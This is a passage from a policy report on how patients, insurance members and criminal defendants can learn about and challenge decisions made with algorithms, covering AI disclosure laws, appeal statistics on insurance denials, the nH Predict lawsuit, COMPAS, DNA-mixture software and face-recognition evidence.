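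Some states require clinicians to tell patients about AI directly. Since September 2025, a Texas law has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to disclose it and to review the records it generates, according to the Texas Academy of Family Physicians' *New Texas laws require health care providers to disclose AI use*. A second Texas law, in force since January 2026, covers AI used in any health service or treatment. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients* says providers must tell the patient by the day the service begins or, in an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible. Neither law gives specific guidance on how to disclose AI use, according to TMLT's *New AI disclosure requirements for physicians passed into Texas law*, so each practice writes its own procedure. A patient might get a general statement at the first visit and still not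 know which later results came from AI.

Under California law, clinics that use generative AI to write patient messages containing clinical information must say so and explain how to reach a human clinician, according to Fenwick's *The New Regulatory Reality for AI in Healthcare*. Learnsignal's *Texas's New AI Healthcare Laws* notes an exception for messages that a licensed clinician has reviewed. If that clinician overlooks an error, the patient gets the wrong information without being told that AI wrote it.

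In England, staff don't need a patient's opt-in consent to use an AI scribe, but under the guidance they should mention it at the start of the session. In Healthwatch England's poll, 81% wanted staff to tell them and ask for consent. Healthwatch recommends telling patients about the scribe when they book and giving them a contact for reporting errors in their records.

### A right to contest an AI diagnosis

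The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm have proposed giving patients a right to contest diagnoses made with AI. To use this right, a patient would need to know how the system uses their data, what biases it may have, how well it performs, and how the work is divided between the system and the clinicians. *Digital pathology implementation in cancer diagnostics* applies Ploug's argument to tissue samples, so the patient would learn how the system uses their slides.

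The proposal could help patients question a diagnosis even though they can't read the images. Suppose a system finds cancer in a biopsy, and the patient learns that the system performs poorly on people with her other medical condition and that no pathologist examined the slide. She still can't tell whether the diagnosis is wrong, but she has a good reason to ask a pathologist to check the slide.

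One objection is that this information may burden or alarm patients without helping them. Few patients can judge performance statistics, and some might turn down a useful test because AI is involved. Healthwatch England heard from a patient who felt self-conscious with a scribe in the room, and warns that others may avoid sensitive subjects. But about 60% of those polled said they would be more comfortable with scribes if someone explained how the technology worked or how it used their data. The poll measured only what people expect to feel, and it covered scribes, which are less frightening than a possible cancer diagnosis.

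Another objection is that patients don't normally choose how a laboratory does its work. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* explains that the law in England largely leaves the processing of samples to professionals, and that it is unclear whether a patient could refuse to have AI analyse a slide. A right to a second reading would interfere less than a right to refuse, since the laboratory could keep using AI. It would also give worried patients a way to act on learning that AI was involved, which a notice alone does not. The second reading would take specialists' time, and the reader would need to examine the image before seeing the AI's answer, to avoid deferring to it.

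Even then, the right would mostly help patients who doubt their diagnosis. A patient whose cancer the system has missed is told the result is clear, and so has little reason to contest it. To find those errors, a hospital would have to recheck a sample of its all-clear results without waiting for patients to ask.

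## What can appeals reveal about algorithm-assisted insurance denials?

When an insurer refuses to pay for treatment, the patient gets a letter and can appeal, whereas a patient with a false all-clear has nothing to challenge. Many US health insurers must report how often appeals succeed. Critics sometimes treat this success rate as the share of decisions that were wrong. The plaintiffs in the best-known lawsuit over an insurance algorithm do this with a figure of 90%.

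### From request to refusal

Under *prior authorisation*, a doctor must get the insurer's approval before the patient receives treatment. The doctor's office sends a request with the diagnosis and supporting records, and the insurer or its contractor compares them with coverage criteria. Software may approve a simple request at once, pass a doubtful one to a nurse or doctor, or predict how much care the patient will need. If the insurer refuses, the patient or the doctor can appeal to the insurer and then, in many cases, to an outside reviewer.

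*Claims review* happens after treatment. The hospital or clinic sends a bill with codes for the diagnosis and the service, and software checks the codes against the insurer's rules. If the insurer refuses to pay, the patient may have to. For a long stay in a nursing facility, an insurer may approve the admission and later decide when to stop paying. Medicare patients then get a notice at least two days before their coverage ends.

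Insurers use prior authorisation to avoid paying for unnecessary care, and automation can make it faster. In *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), the health policy research group KFF found that large insurers typically answered standard requests in about a day in 2025, although the rules allowed about two weeks. KFF attributes this speed at least partly to AI and electronic systems.

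A refusal letter names the service, gives a reason and explains how to appeal. California Insider's *Medicare Advantage Denials Hit Six Year High* reports that insurers have had to make the reason specific since January 2026. But an insurer can give a specific reason without mentioning software. Suppose an insurer writes that a patient can now walk with a frame and no longer needs daily nursing. The family can dispute that from what they see at the bedside, but they can't tell whether the reviewer started from the patient's notes or from a predicted discharge date.

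### What insurers report

The most complete figures come from Medicare Advantage. Medicare is the federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people, and more than half of its members choose a privately run Medicare Advantage plan. In 2024 these insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part, 7.7% of the total, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed. About 380,000 appeals therefore succeeded at least in part, while nobody appealed the other 3.6 million refusals.

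The pattern is different in Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which people buy for themselves. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers bills for treatment that patients had already received. Insurers refused 19% of in-network claims, about 85 million. Patients appealed roughly 0.3% of these refusals, and insurers upheld 66% of the decisions they reconsidered. Only 5% of the reasons insurers gave for refusals concerned medical necessity, while 25% were administrative, such as duplicate claims or missing information, and 36% fell under "other".

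According to KFF's figures for 2025, the largest insurers refused 12% of standard prior authorisation requests in Medicare Advantage and 18% in marketplace plans. Of the refusals that people appealed, they overturned 67% in Medicare Advantage and 43% in marketplace plans. The Medicare Advantage overturn rate isn't directly comparable with the higher rate from the year before, because KFF calculated the 2025 rate using only standard requests and weighted the insurers by enrolment. Insurers didn't have to report how many appeals they received, so one that reports overturning 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

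The share of requests an insurer refuses is a poor guide to how it treats patients. In 2024, UnitedHealth refused 12.8% of Medicare Advantage requests and Elevance refused 4.2%. But Elevance handled three requests per member and UnitedHealth handled one, so each issued about 13 refusals per 100 members.

### What the unappealed denials could hide

Suppose that insurers refuse 1,000 requests, patients appeal 110 of the refusals, and 88 of them win. If we count every overturned refusal as an error and every upheld one as correct, the appeals reveal 88 errors and 22 correct decisions. Nobody has reviewed the other 890 refusals, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 8.8%, if all 890 were correct, to 97.8%, if all were wrong.

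If patients appeal a share *a* of denials and insurers overturn a share *v* of those, the error rate among all denials lies between *av* and 1 − *a*(1 − *v*). The gap between these limits is 1 − *a*, the share of denials that nobody appealed. A higher overturn rate raises both limits by the same amount, so it doesn't narrow the gap.

The table applies this to several kinds of denial. The figures for care after a hospital stay come from the inspector general of the US health department, as reported in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026).

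| Denials | Appealed | Overturned | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing facilities | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |
| Medicare Advantage, inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13.3% | 82.3% |
| Medicare Advantage, long-term care hospitals | 36% | 36% | 13.0% | 77.0% |
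| Marketplace plans, in-network claims, 2024 | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

These limits would narrow only if the appealed cases were typical of the rest, and they probably aren't. Doctors are more likely to spend time on an appeal they expect to win, which would make the appealed denials more likely than average to be wrong. But people also fail to appeal for reasons unrelated to the merits. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. Patients just out of hospital may be too ill to argue, or may go home while they could still appeal.

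If people mostly appealed the strongest cases, a higher appeal rate should come with a smaller share of refusals overturned on appeal, because the additional cases would be weaker. The care settings in the table fit this pattern, with long-term care hospitals having the highest appeal rate and the smallest share overturned. Individual insurers don't fit it. In 2024, patients appealed 19.9% of refusals by CVS Health and 1.6% of those by Kaiser, yet CVS overturned more than 90% of appealed refusals and Kaiser 51%. Neither comparison can establish whether people mostly appeal the strongest cases, because insurers and care settings differ in too many other ways.

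An overturned denial isn't always an error, either. KFF points out that the first request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment. If a doctor requests 14 therapy sessions but forgets to attach the assessment, an insurer can reasonably refuse, then approve the sessions when the assessment arrives with the appeal. If this explained half of the 88 successful appeals in the example, the lowest possible error rate would fall from 8.8% to 4.4%. The patient still has to wait, and in the inspector general's cases an initial refusal delayed care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average.

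Insurers also have reasons to reverse denials that don't depend on the patient's condition. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there can lower the plan's public star rating. Marketplace plans have no automatic outside review. This may be why Centene overturned more than 90% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage in 2025 but 54% in its marketplace plans. A low overturn rate can therefore reflect weak review. Similarly, Arkansas claimants lost most of their appeals while the state's software contained coding errors.

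Checking a random sample of denials avoids the bias that arises because only some patients appeal. In a 2022 report, the inspector general's office reviewed 250 prior authorisation refusals from one week in June 2019 and found that 13% had met Medicare's coverage rules. In 2019 patients appealed 7.5% of refusals and insurers overturned roughly eight in ten of those, so appeals corrected about 6% of all refusals. On these figures, about half of the wrong refusals went uncorrected. The error rate among all refusals was also far lower than the 80% overturn rate might suggest. The sample is old and small, and insurers have automated more of the work since then.

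The inspector general's latest figures on nursing facilities are more worrying. At least 17% of all nursing facility denials were overturned on appeal, although most families never appealed. The AMA's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* quotes the office's conclusion that the 95% overturn rate among appealed denials "raises concerns about denials that were not appealed".

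None of these statistics separates decisions made with an algorithm from those made without one. The Medicare Advantage data also don't break down denials by type of service, although the government is piloting more detailed reporting and expects to require it in 2027. Appeals also can't reveal treatment that an insurer wrongly approved, because patients don't appeal approvals.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

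Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in spring 2022. Potter (2026) recounts in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. Lokken's family disagreed and paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In November 2023, his estate and another family sued UnitedHealth on behalf of patients across the country.

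The case concerns nH Predict, a program built by naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary. It compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. Patients with similar records may recover at very different speeds, so predictions that are accurate on average can still be wrong for an individual patient. The danger is that staff treat the estimate as a limit. Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, describes internal documents in which naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days, which is less than five hours for a 20-day prediction. Staff who missed the target risked discipline.

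UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It describes the tool as a guide and says that clinicians decide, using Medicare's criteria.

In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the plaintiffs allege that the nH Predict model has a "90% error rate" and that UnitedHealth knows it. According to a summary in the AI Incident Database, members allegedly won over 90% of their appeals against denials based on the model's estimates, whether they appealed to the insurer or to federal administrative law judges. The 90% is therefore the share of appealed denials that were overturned. The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, the error rate among all the denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

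The 0.2% figure is uncertain. It is far below the 11.5% that KFF reports for Medicare Advantage as a whole and closer to the rate for marketplace claims. The inspector general's findings give firmer support to the plaintiffs' concern about naviHealth. According to the American Hospital Association (AHA), naviHealth handled half of all requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. It refused 14% of the requests it handled, while insurers that reviewed requests themselves refused 11% and other contractors refused 9%. Insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed. But these figures cover admissions, whereas Lokken's dispute was about when a stay should end, and they don't show what part nH Predict played.

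A federal judge dismissed several of the claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. The claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith survived, because UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. UnitedHealth then asked to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' own cases. The court refused in September 2025 because splitting the process would cause delay and duplication, as Becker's reported in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

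The two sides went on arguing about what UnitedHealth had to hand over. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March, the magistrate judge gave the plaintiffs much of what they wanted:

- documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers intended, and whether they designed it to supplant doctors' decisions
- projected savings on care after hospital from UnitedHealth's purchase of naviHealth
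- performance reviews, pay and disciplinary records for the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations
- records of UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board on its oversight of the tool
- the names of staff who helped decide to end cover for 300 patients, since UnitedHealth said that naming everyone involved would mean listing thousands of people

UnitedHealth had argued that some of these requests rested on a "faulty premise" because nH Predict doesn't decide coverage. The judge left that question for later but ruled that the documents were relevant. Most of them must go back to 2017, before UnitedHealth began using the tool, so that the plaintiffs can compare its practices before and after. The order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019.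 That comparison alone can't isolate the program's effect, because UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time.

The judge did not order UnitedHealth to produce nH Predict's source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines, because they weren't relevant to the contract claims. To win, the plaintiffs have to show that UnitedHealth broke its promise about who would decide coverage, but not that the predictions were wrong. One of their measures of damages doesn't depend on accuracy either. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) describes a "price premium", the extra amount that members paid for plans worth less than promised. The case could therefore end in a large award without any finding on how often nH Predict was wrong.

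The case has not reached trial, and no court has decided whether nH Predict made the decisions. On 1 September 2026 the magistrate judge allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence based on its premium filings with the government, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). In the same entry, the judge moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and asked both sides to propose other new dates. Under the earlier timetable in Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs had until 31 December to ask the court to certify a class, and the case was to be ready for trial in December 2027.

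### Cigna and the one-second review

Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar lawsuit. Plaintiffs allege that a different system, PxDx, let doctors at Cigna, another large insurer, refuse claims in batches. Potter puts the rate at about one claim a second, which would be too fast for a doctor to open a patient's file, let alone consider what was in it.

Cigna has replied that PxDx is a simple sorting tool that matches codes and doesn't use AI. It also points out that the reviews happen after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from getting care. The reviews can still leave a patient with a bill.

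Cigna says PxDx checks whether a test is on a list of approved tests for the patient's diagnosis. If that is right, spending longer on each claim might not have caught many more errors, because a doctor who only confirms the match will approve the same refusals in ten seconds as in one. To find a wrong refusal, the doctor would have to consider whether the list was right or whether the patient had a good reason for an unusual test. Review times can therefore show that nobody considered the patient's circumstances, but not how many refusals were wrong.

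### Medicare's own experiment

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required prior authorisation. In January 2026 it began a trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies use AI to help review requests for selected services, including skin substitutes for chronic wounds, nerve-stimulator implants and some treatments for orthopaedic pain.

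The government chose these services because it considers them vulnerable to fraud or abuse. KFF reports that an earlier trial of prior authorisation for non-emergency ambulance journeys saved Medicare about $650 million over four years and met the requirements for a national programme. The trial is good evidence that checking requests in advance can save money, but it didn't test whether AI can do the checking well. Under WISeR, the companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for quality, which gives them a reason to refuse doubtful requests. A licensed clinician must make any refusal, and is supposed to stop the companies from refusing good requests.

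The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued Medicare's administrators for records of the programme in March 2026. EFF (2026) argued that using an algorithm to judge treatment could delay or deny necessary care, and that the public knew little about the system. The group has since published two sets of records. In *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) describe delays, refusals, "operational chaos" and reports of patient harm, and announce more than 800 further pages of records. Such records can expose faults that annual statistics would not, but without the total number of requests they can't show how common the faults are or whether AI caused them.

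Appeals may not reveal much about WISeR either. In 2022, the last year with comparable figures, patients and suppliers appealed 6.4% of prior authorisation refusals in traditional Medicare and won 28.7% of those appeals. The success rate was 26% for ambulance journeys and 64% for medical equipment, so a change in the mix of services could move the overall rate even if reviewers' accuracy stayed the same.

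### Laws that require a clinician to decide

Federal rules require a physician or another suitable health professional to review a Medicare Advantage denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. Since 2024, insurers have also had to apply coverage criteria no stricter than those of traditional Medicare. In guidance that February, Medicare's administrators said an insurer could use an algorithm to help make a decision but had to consider the individual patient. In an example close to the Lokken case, they said an insurer can't end care in a nursing facility based only on a predicted length of stay.

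Some states have gone further. In California, only a licensed physician or other qualified professional may refuse care on grounds of medical necessity, and since January 2025 an insurer's AI tool may not rely solely on data about groups of patients. In Texas, companies that review requests may not use an automated system to make a refusal, even in part. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to personally review each refusal based on medical necessity, without relying solely on someone else's recommendation. Congress was still considering AI legislation in May 2026, when KFF published *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review*.

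The state laws protect fewer people than their wording suggests. They generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage, which federal law governs, or to employers' self-funded plans, which KFF says cover most insured people under 65.

A clinician who must sign off on refusals can catch an error only if they have time to look and are free to disagree. Research on human reviewers gives reasons to doubt that a signature shows either. NaviHealth could have pursued its alleged 1% target even with a clinician signing every refusal. The best evidence of real review would be how long reviewers spend on a case and how often they depart from the program's recommendation. The clinician-review rules don't entitle patients to either figure, or to the prediction made about them. California lets its regulators inspect an insurer's tool but gives patients no matching right to see what it predicted about them.

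More people may appeal as AI makes appeal letters easier to write, but they will still be arguing against the reason given in the refusal letter. Lokken's lawyers needed more than two years and a court order to get broad access to documents about nH Predict, and the order excludes the data and rules behind its predictions. A family given two days' notice that nursing care will end has to appeal without any of this information.

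## How can defendants test machine-generated evidence and risk scores?

People accused of crimes have stronger rights to see the evidence against them than patients or insurance members do. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) that prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the defence. The defendant can also cross-examine the prosecution's witnesses and call an expert to contradict them. Adversarial trials rely on these safeguards to expose errors, but the safeguards work less well when the evidence comes from software. Prosecutors can hand over only what they can get, and a company may keep its program's code secret. The witness who ran the program may know how to operate it but not how it reached its answer. A defence expert needs access to the program, and somebody has to pay for the expert's work.

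### Risk scores at sentencing

Wisconsin prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances* reports that he pleaded guilty to lesser charges, including attempting to flee an officer. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison cited his high-risk score from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely people are to reoffend by comparing them with similar offenders.

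Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process because Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, would not reveal how it worked, so he couldn't challenge its scientific validity. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the argument in July 2016. It held that judges may consider a COMPAS score, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the determining factor in whether the person can be supervised safely in the community. The court also noted that independent factors supported Loomis's sentence.

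The court also required any report containing a score to warn the judge that:

- Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret, so the score doesn't reveal how the program weighs each factor
- the score describes groups of offenders and cannot identify a particular person as high-risk
- some studies suggest that the program rates too many minority offenders as high-risk
- nobody had validated it on Wisconsin's population
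- its developers did not design it for sentencing

A Harvard Law Review comment, *State v. Loomis* (2017), criticises this "written advisement" because judges learn from it that they should be sceptical, but not how strong the criticisms are. A judge who reads that a score may be biased still doesn't know whether to treat a rating of eight as a seven or a three.

The court pointed out that Loomis could check the answers and criminal record that went into his score, but finding an error in them may not be enough to challenge the result. In *Code of Silence* (2017), the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler describes how a New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez after COMPAS rated him a high risk. Rodríguez found a wrong answer on his form, but he couldn't show how much it had raised his score because the weights were secret.

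Outsiders can test a secret scoring system without its code if they can get enough scores and find out what the people scored did afterwards. ProPublica, a news organisation, did this in 2016 for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher-risk. Northpointe replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. Both findings can be true if the two groups reoffend at different rates overall. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* notes that the Wisconsin court cited ProPublica's analysis as a reason for caution. But the analysis needed thousands of people's records, which a defendant awaiting sentence is unlikely to have.

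### DNA mixtures and source code

A swab from a gun may contain traces of DNA from several people. Programs such as TrueAllele and STRmix estimate how well the mixture fits a suspect's profile, and report a *likelihood ratio*:

LR = P(data, if the suspect contributed) ÷ P(data, if an unrelated person contributed instead)

A likelihood ratio of one million means that the data are a million times more probable if the suspect contributed DNA than if a stranger did. The odds that the suspect contributed are this ratio multiplied by the odds before the test, so they are not necessarily a million to one. If the suspect were one of about 500,000 people equally likely to have left the DNA, the odds would start at roughly 1 to 500,000 and rise to 2 to 1, a probability of about two-thirds. If other evidence had already put the odds at 1 to 10, they would rise to 100,000 to 1. Even then, the ratio concerns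 only whose DNA it is, not how it got there.

The ratio also depends on choices in the program, such as how large a signal has to be before it counts as DNA. In 2023, the criminologist William Thompson described a federal case in which two programs analysed the same evidence. Both results favoured the defendant, but STRmix calculated that the data were 24 times more probable if he had not contributed DNA, while TrueAllele calculated that they were between 1.2 million and 16.7 million times more probable. A jury that heard only one of these figures would not have known how much the result depended on the choice of program.

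In New Jersey, prosecutors used TrueAllele against Corey Pickett, whom they accused of a 2017 shooting in Jersey City. Pickett asked for the source code, the programmers' instructions that determine what the software does. Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, offered to let his expert inspect the code under supervision, but the expert could take only handwritten notes and would be liable for $1 million if he or she mishandled the material. The company also argued that reading the 170,000 lines of code was impractical, estimating that it would take eight and a half years at ten lines an hour.

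The New Jersey Appellate Division ruled for Pickett in February 2021. It reasoned that without access to the code, the trial judge could not make an informed decision on whether the program was reliable enough to use. "Hiding the source code is not the answer," the court wrote, and said that the company should produce it under a protective order, which restricts who may see the material and what they may do with it. A defence expert does not compete with the company, and trade-secret law exists to stop competitors from stealing a company's work.

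Courts elsewhere had often refused such requests. Criminal Legal News reports that the New Jersey judges called those rulings a "house of cards" because later courts had relied on one early decision without examining its reasoning. The judges preferred a precedent from their own state, *State v. Chun* (2008), in which the New Jersey Supreme Court had ordered the maker of a breathalyser to disclose the device's code. Reviewers found a programming fault that could affect the result when police took a third breath sample. Disclosure led to a correction, and the court still accepted the device as generally reliable, subject to conditions.

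Under *Pickett*, if the prosecution shows good cause to keep source code confidential, the defendant must show a "particularized need" for it. Judges consider whether the request has a rational basis, including any expert support, how specific it is, whether a protective order could safeguard the company's property, and anything else particular to the case. A defendant who can't afford an expert will find this test hard to meet.

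### Face-recognition matches

Face-recognition evidence may never reach the jury. Police submit a photograph, called a *probe*, and the program ranks pictures in a database by how closely they resemble it. An officer picks a candidate, and a witness may then identify that person in a line-up. At trial the prosecution can rely on the witness's identification without mentioning the search.

The witness is a weaker check than an independent identification would be, because the same resemblance can lead both the program and the witness to the wrong person. If a database holds photographs of 10 million people, and one stranger in 100,000 looks very like the culprit, the database will contain about 100 such strangers. If the culprit isn't in it, the program can still put one of them at the top of the list, and a witness who sees that person's photograph beside five less similar faces may well choose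 it.

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop and held him for about 30 hours. After a face-recognition search, a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video picked him out of a set of photographs. Detroit settled his lawsuit in 2024 and agreed not to arrest people based only on a face-recognition search, or on a line-up that directly follows one without independent evidence.

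In other cases, routine checks would have cast doubt on the match. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, used face recognition to identify Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, as a suspect in a bank fraud. She spent nearly six months in jail, although bank records showed she was more than 1,200 miles away at the time of the fraud, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification*. Randal Reid, from Georgia, spent nearly a week in jail over crimes in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* reports that the sheriff's office agreed to pay him $200,000.

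A judge reviewing an arrest warrant application could catch some of these errors, but only if the police describe the search and mention evidence against the match. Robert Dillon, who was arrested in Florida in 2024, alleges that the police did neither adequately. According to *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, by the ACLU of Florida, which represents him, police relied on a possible match from grainy photographs and a restaurant employee's choice from a line-up. The ACLU says the warrant application left out that the suspect was a regular at the restaurant, while Dillon lived five hours away, and that a search of number-plate records had found no trace of his car nearby.

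The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* describes a woman jailed for six months in Maryland as the country's fourteenth known victim of a wrongful arrest involving face recognition. Fourteen is a minimum because it leaves out people who never learned that police had used it.

### What the defence can learn about a search

Francisco Arteaga learned that face recognition had led police to him after a 2019 robbery in New Jersey. According to a summary by New Jersey Courts, a state intelligence centre found no match for the robber. Police then sent the video to New York, where a detective took a different still from it and offered Arteaga as a possible match. Two eyewitnesses later chose his photograph from a set of six.

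Arteaga asked for thirteen items, including the source code, error rates, edited versions of the probe, the full list of candidates and the analyst's qualifications. In 2023, with an expert's support, he persuaded the New Jersey Appellate Division that he needed them all. *New Jersey v. Arteaga Appellate Decision*, from the national association of defence lawyers (NACDL), calls this the first appellate ruling that such information falls under *Brady*.

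The New Jersey Supreme Court narrowed that ruling on 24 June 2026 in *State v. Tybear Miles*, a case about a fatal shooting in Jersey City. An informant who had not seen the shooting identified a man in video from nearby as "Fat Daddy" and gave police his Instagram username. Police ran his profile photograph through a face-recognition program, which returned Tybear Miles among other possible matches. Relatives and acquaintances later identified people in footage of the area, but nobody identified Miles as the gunman.

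The prosecution said that the search was only an investigative tool, that it would not use the search at trial, and that the informant's tip would have led to Miles anyway. It gave the defence four pages of results, apparently from two searches. One ranked Miles eighth of ten candidates, and the other put five pictures of him in the first five places. State police had no record of either search, so it was unclear who had run them.

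The court held unanimously that prosecutors must identify the program, its version, its operator and its known performance, and explain how they used it. They must also disclose the original and edited probes and the matches. This information could help Miles challenge the investigation, question the later identifications, or argue that another candidate on the list was the killer. The court said that a fair trial will usually require at least this disclosure, even if the jury never hears about the search.

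But the court reversed the order to produce source code and other proprietary information, because the trial judge had not applied the *Pickett* test. Unlike Arteaga, Miles had no statement from an expert, and his own lawyer told the court that he didn't know how helpful the code would be. Miles can ask again once he knows more. This sequence makes sense for face recognition, where a poor probe image or a low-ranked candidate may reveal a problem without anyone reading code. It also partly solves a circular problem in *Pickett*, since an expert can hardly explain what further information is needed without knowing which program police used.

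### Police reports drafted by AI

Police also use AI to write the reports that prosecutors read when deciding on charges. Draft One, sold by the body-camera maker Axon, turns body-camera audio into a draft narrative, which the officer edits and signs. During a test of such software in Heber City, Utah, a draft report said that an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background.

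An officer checking an AI-drafted report will notice an absurd error, such as a stray mention of a frog. A plausible one, such as attributing a bystander's words to the suspect, is harder to spot, and the officer may later remember the event as the report describes it. To find out where the words came from, the defence would need to compare the first draft with the signed report and the recording. In 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation reported that Draft One, Axon's report-writing software, did not keep the first draft. An Axon product manager had said the company designed it this way to avoid creating "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Officers don't ordinarily keep every draft they type themselves either, but they chose the words in those drafts.

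California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, requires police to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report. The report must disclose the use of AI and name the program, and the officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The agency must also record who used the program and which recordings it processed. These rules give the defence something to check, but the law also says that an AI draft is not an officer's statement, so a defence lawyer may have trouble using it in cross-examination as an earlier version of the officer's account.

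### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal case to show that the computer was operating properly. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, considered it burdensome and ineffective. Courts then relied on an older presumption about mechanical devices.

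In 1999, the Post Office began to roll out Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster who ran it responsible. Between then and 2015, it prosecuted about 700 people using Horizon data. Sub-postmasters could see that their accounts didn't balance, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records that might have explained why.

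Seema Misra ran a Post Office branch in Surrey and stood trial in 2010 for stealing about £74,000. She had more help than most defendants, including an expert who examined Horizon and a chance to cross-examine a Fujitsu engineer. But judges refused her requests for fuller records, and the jury convicted her. She went to prison while pregnant. Shortly before the trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff had discussed a bug that produced wrong figures at other branches, but nobody told her lawyers. Even if the bug hadn't affected her branch, knowing about it would have given her expert solid evidence that Horizon could go wrong.

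The scale of the problem emerged after 555 sub-postmasters brought a civil case and obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had created false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. Parliament passed a law in May 2024 that quashed hundreds more without individual appeals.

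The presumption was only one cause. The Post Office also failed in its duty to disclose known faults, and a different rule of evidence might not have made it comply. But the presumption let prosecutors rely on a printout without first proving that the computer worked, and left defendants to find a fault that only the other side could see. The Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on reform from January to April 2025. It suggested focusing on software-generated evidence and excluding everyday digital material such as text messages and breathalyser readings, because a new burden of proof in every drink-driving case could revive the problems that led to the 1999 repeal.

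The barrister Paul Marshall and colleagues had earlier proposed a less drastic change. Anyone relying on a computer record would first have to hand over the system's known-error logs, audits and records of software changes. If these raised real doubts, that party would have to prove that the system was reliable. Misra's lawyers could have learned about the bug at the first stage without knowing what to ask for.

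### A federal rule for AI evidence

US federal courts test expert witnesses under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, so an expert who relies on AI has to defend its reliability. But the rule may not apply if a party offers the AI's output by itself or through a witness who merely ran the program. Proposed Rule 707 would extend the reliability test to output offered in these ways.

In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), the committee's chair, federal judge Jesse Furman, describes the rule and its revision. The party offering the evidence would have to show that the evidence helps the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. The rule would cover only output that would count as expert testimony if a human gave it.

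| | Published in August 2025 | Revised in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert | Products of artificial intelligence offered without an expert |
| Reliability standard | Refers to Rule 702 | Sets out the same standard in full |
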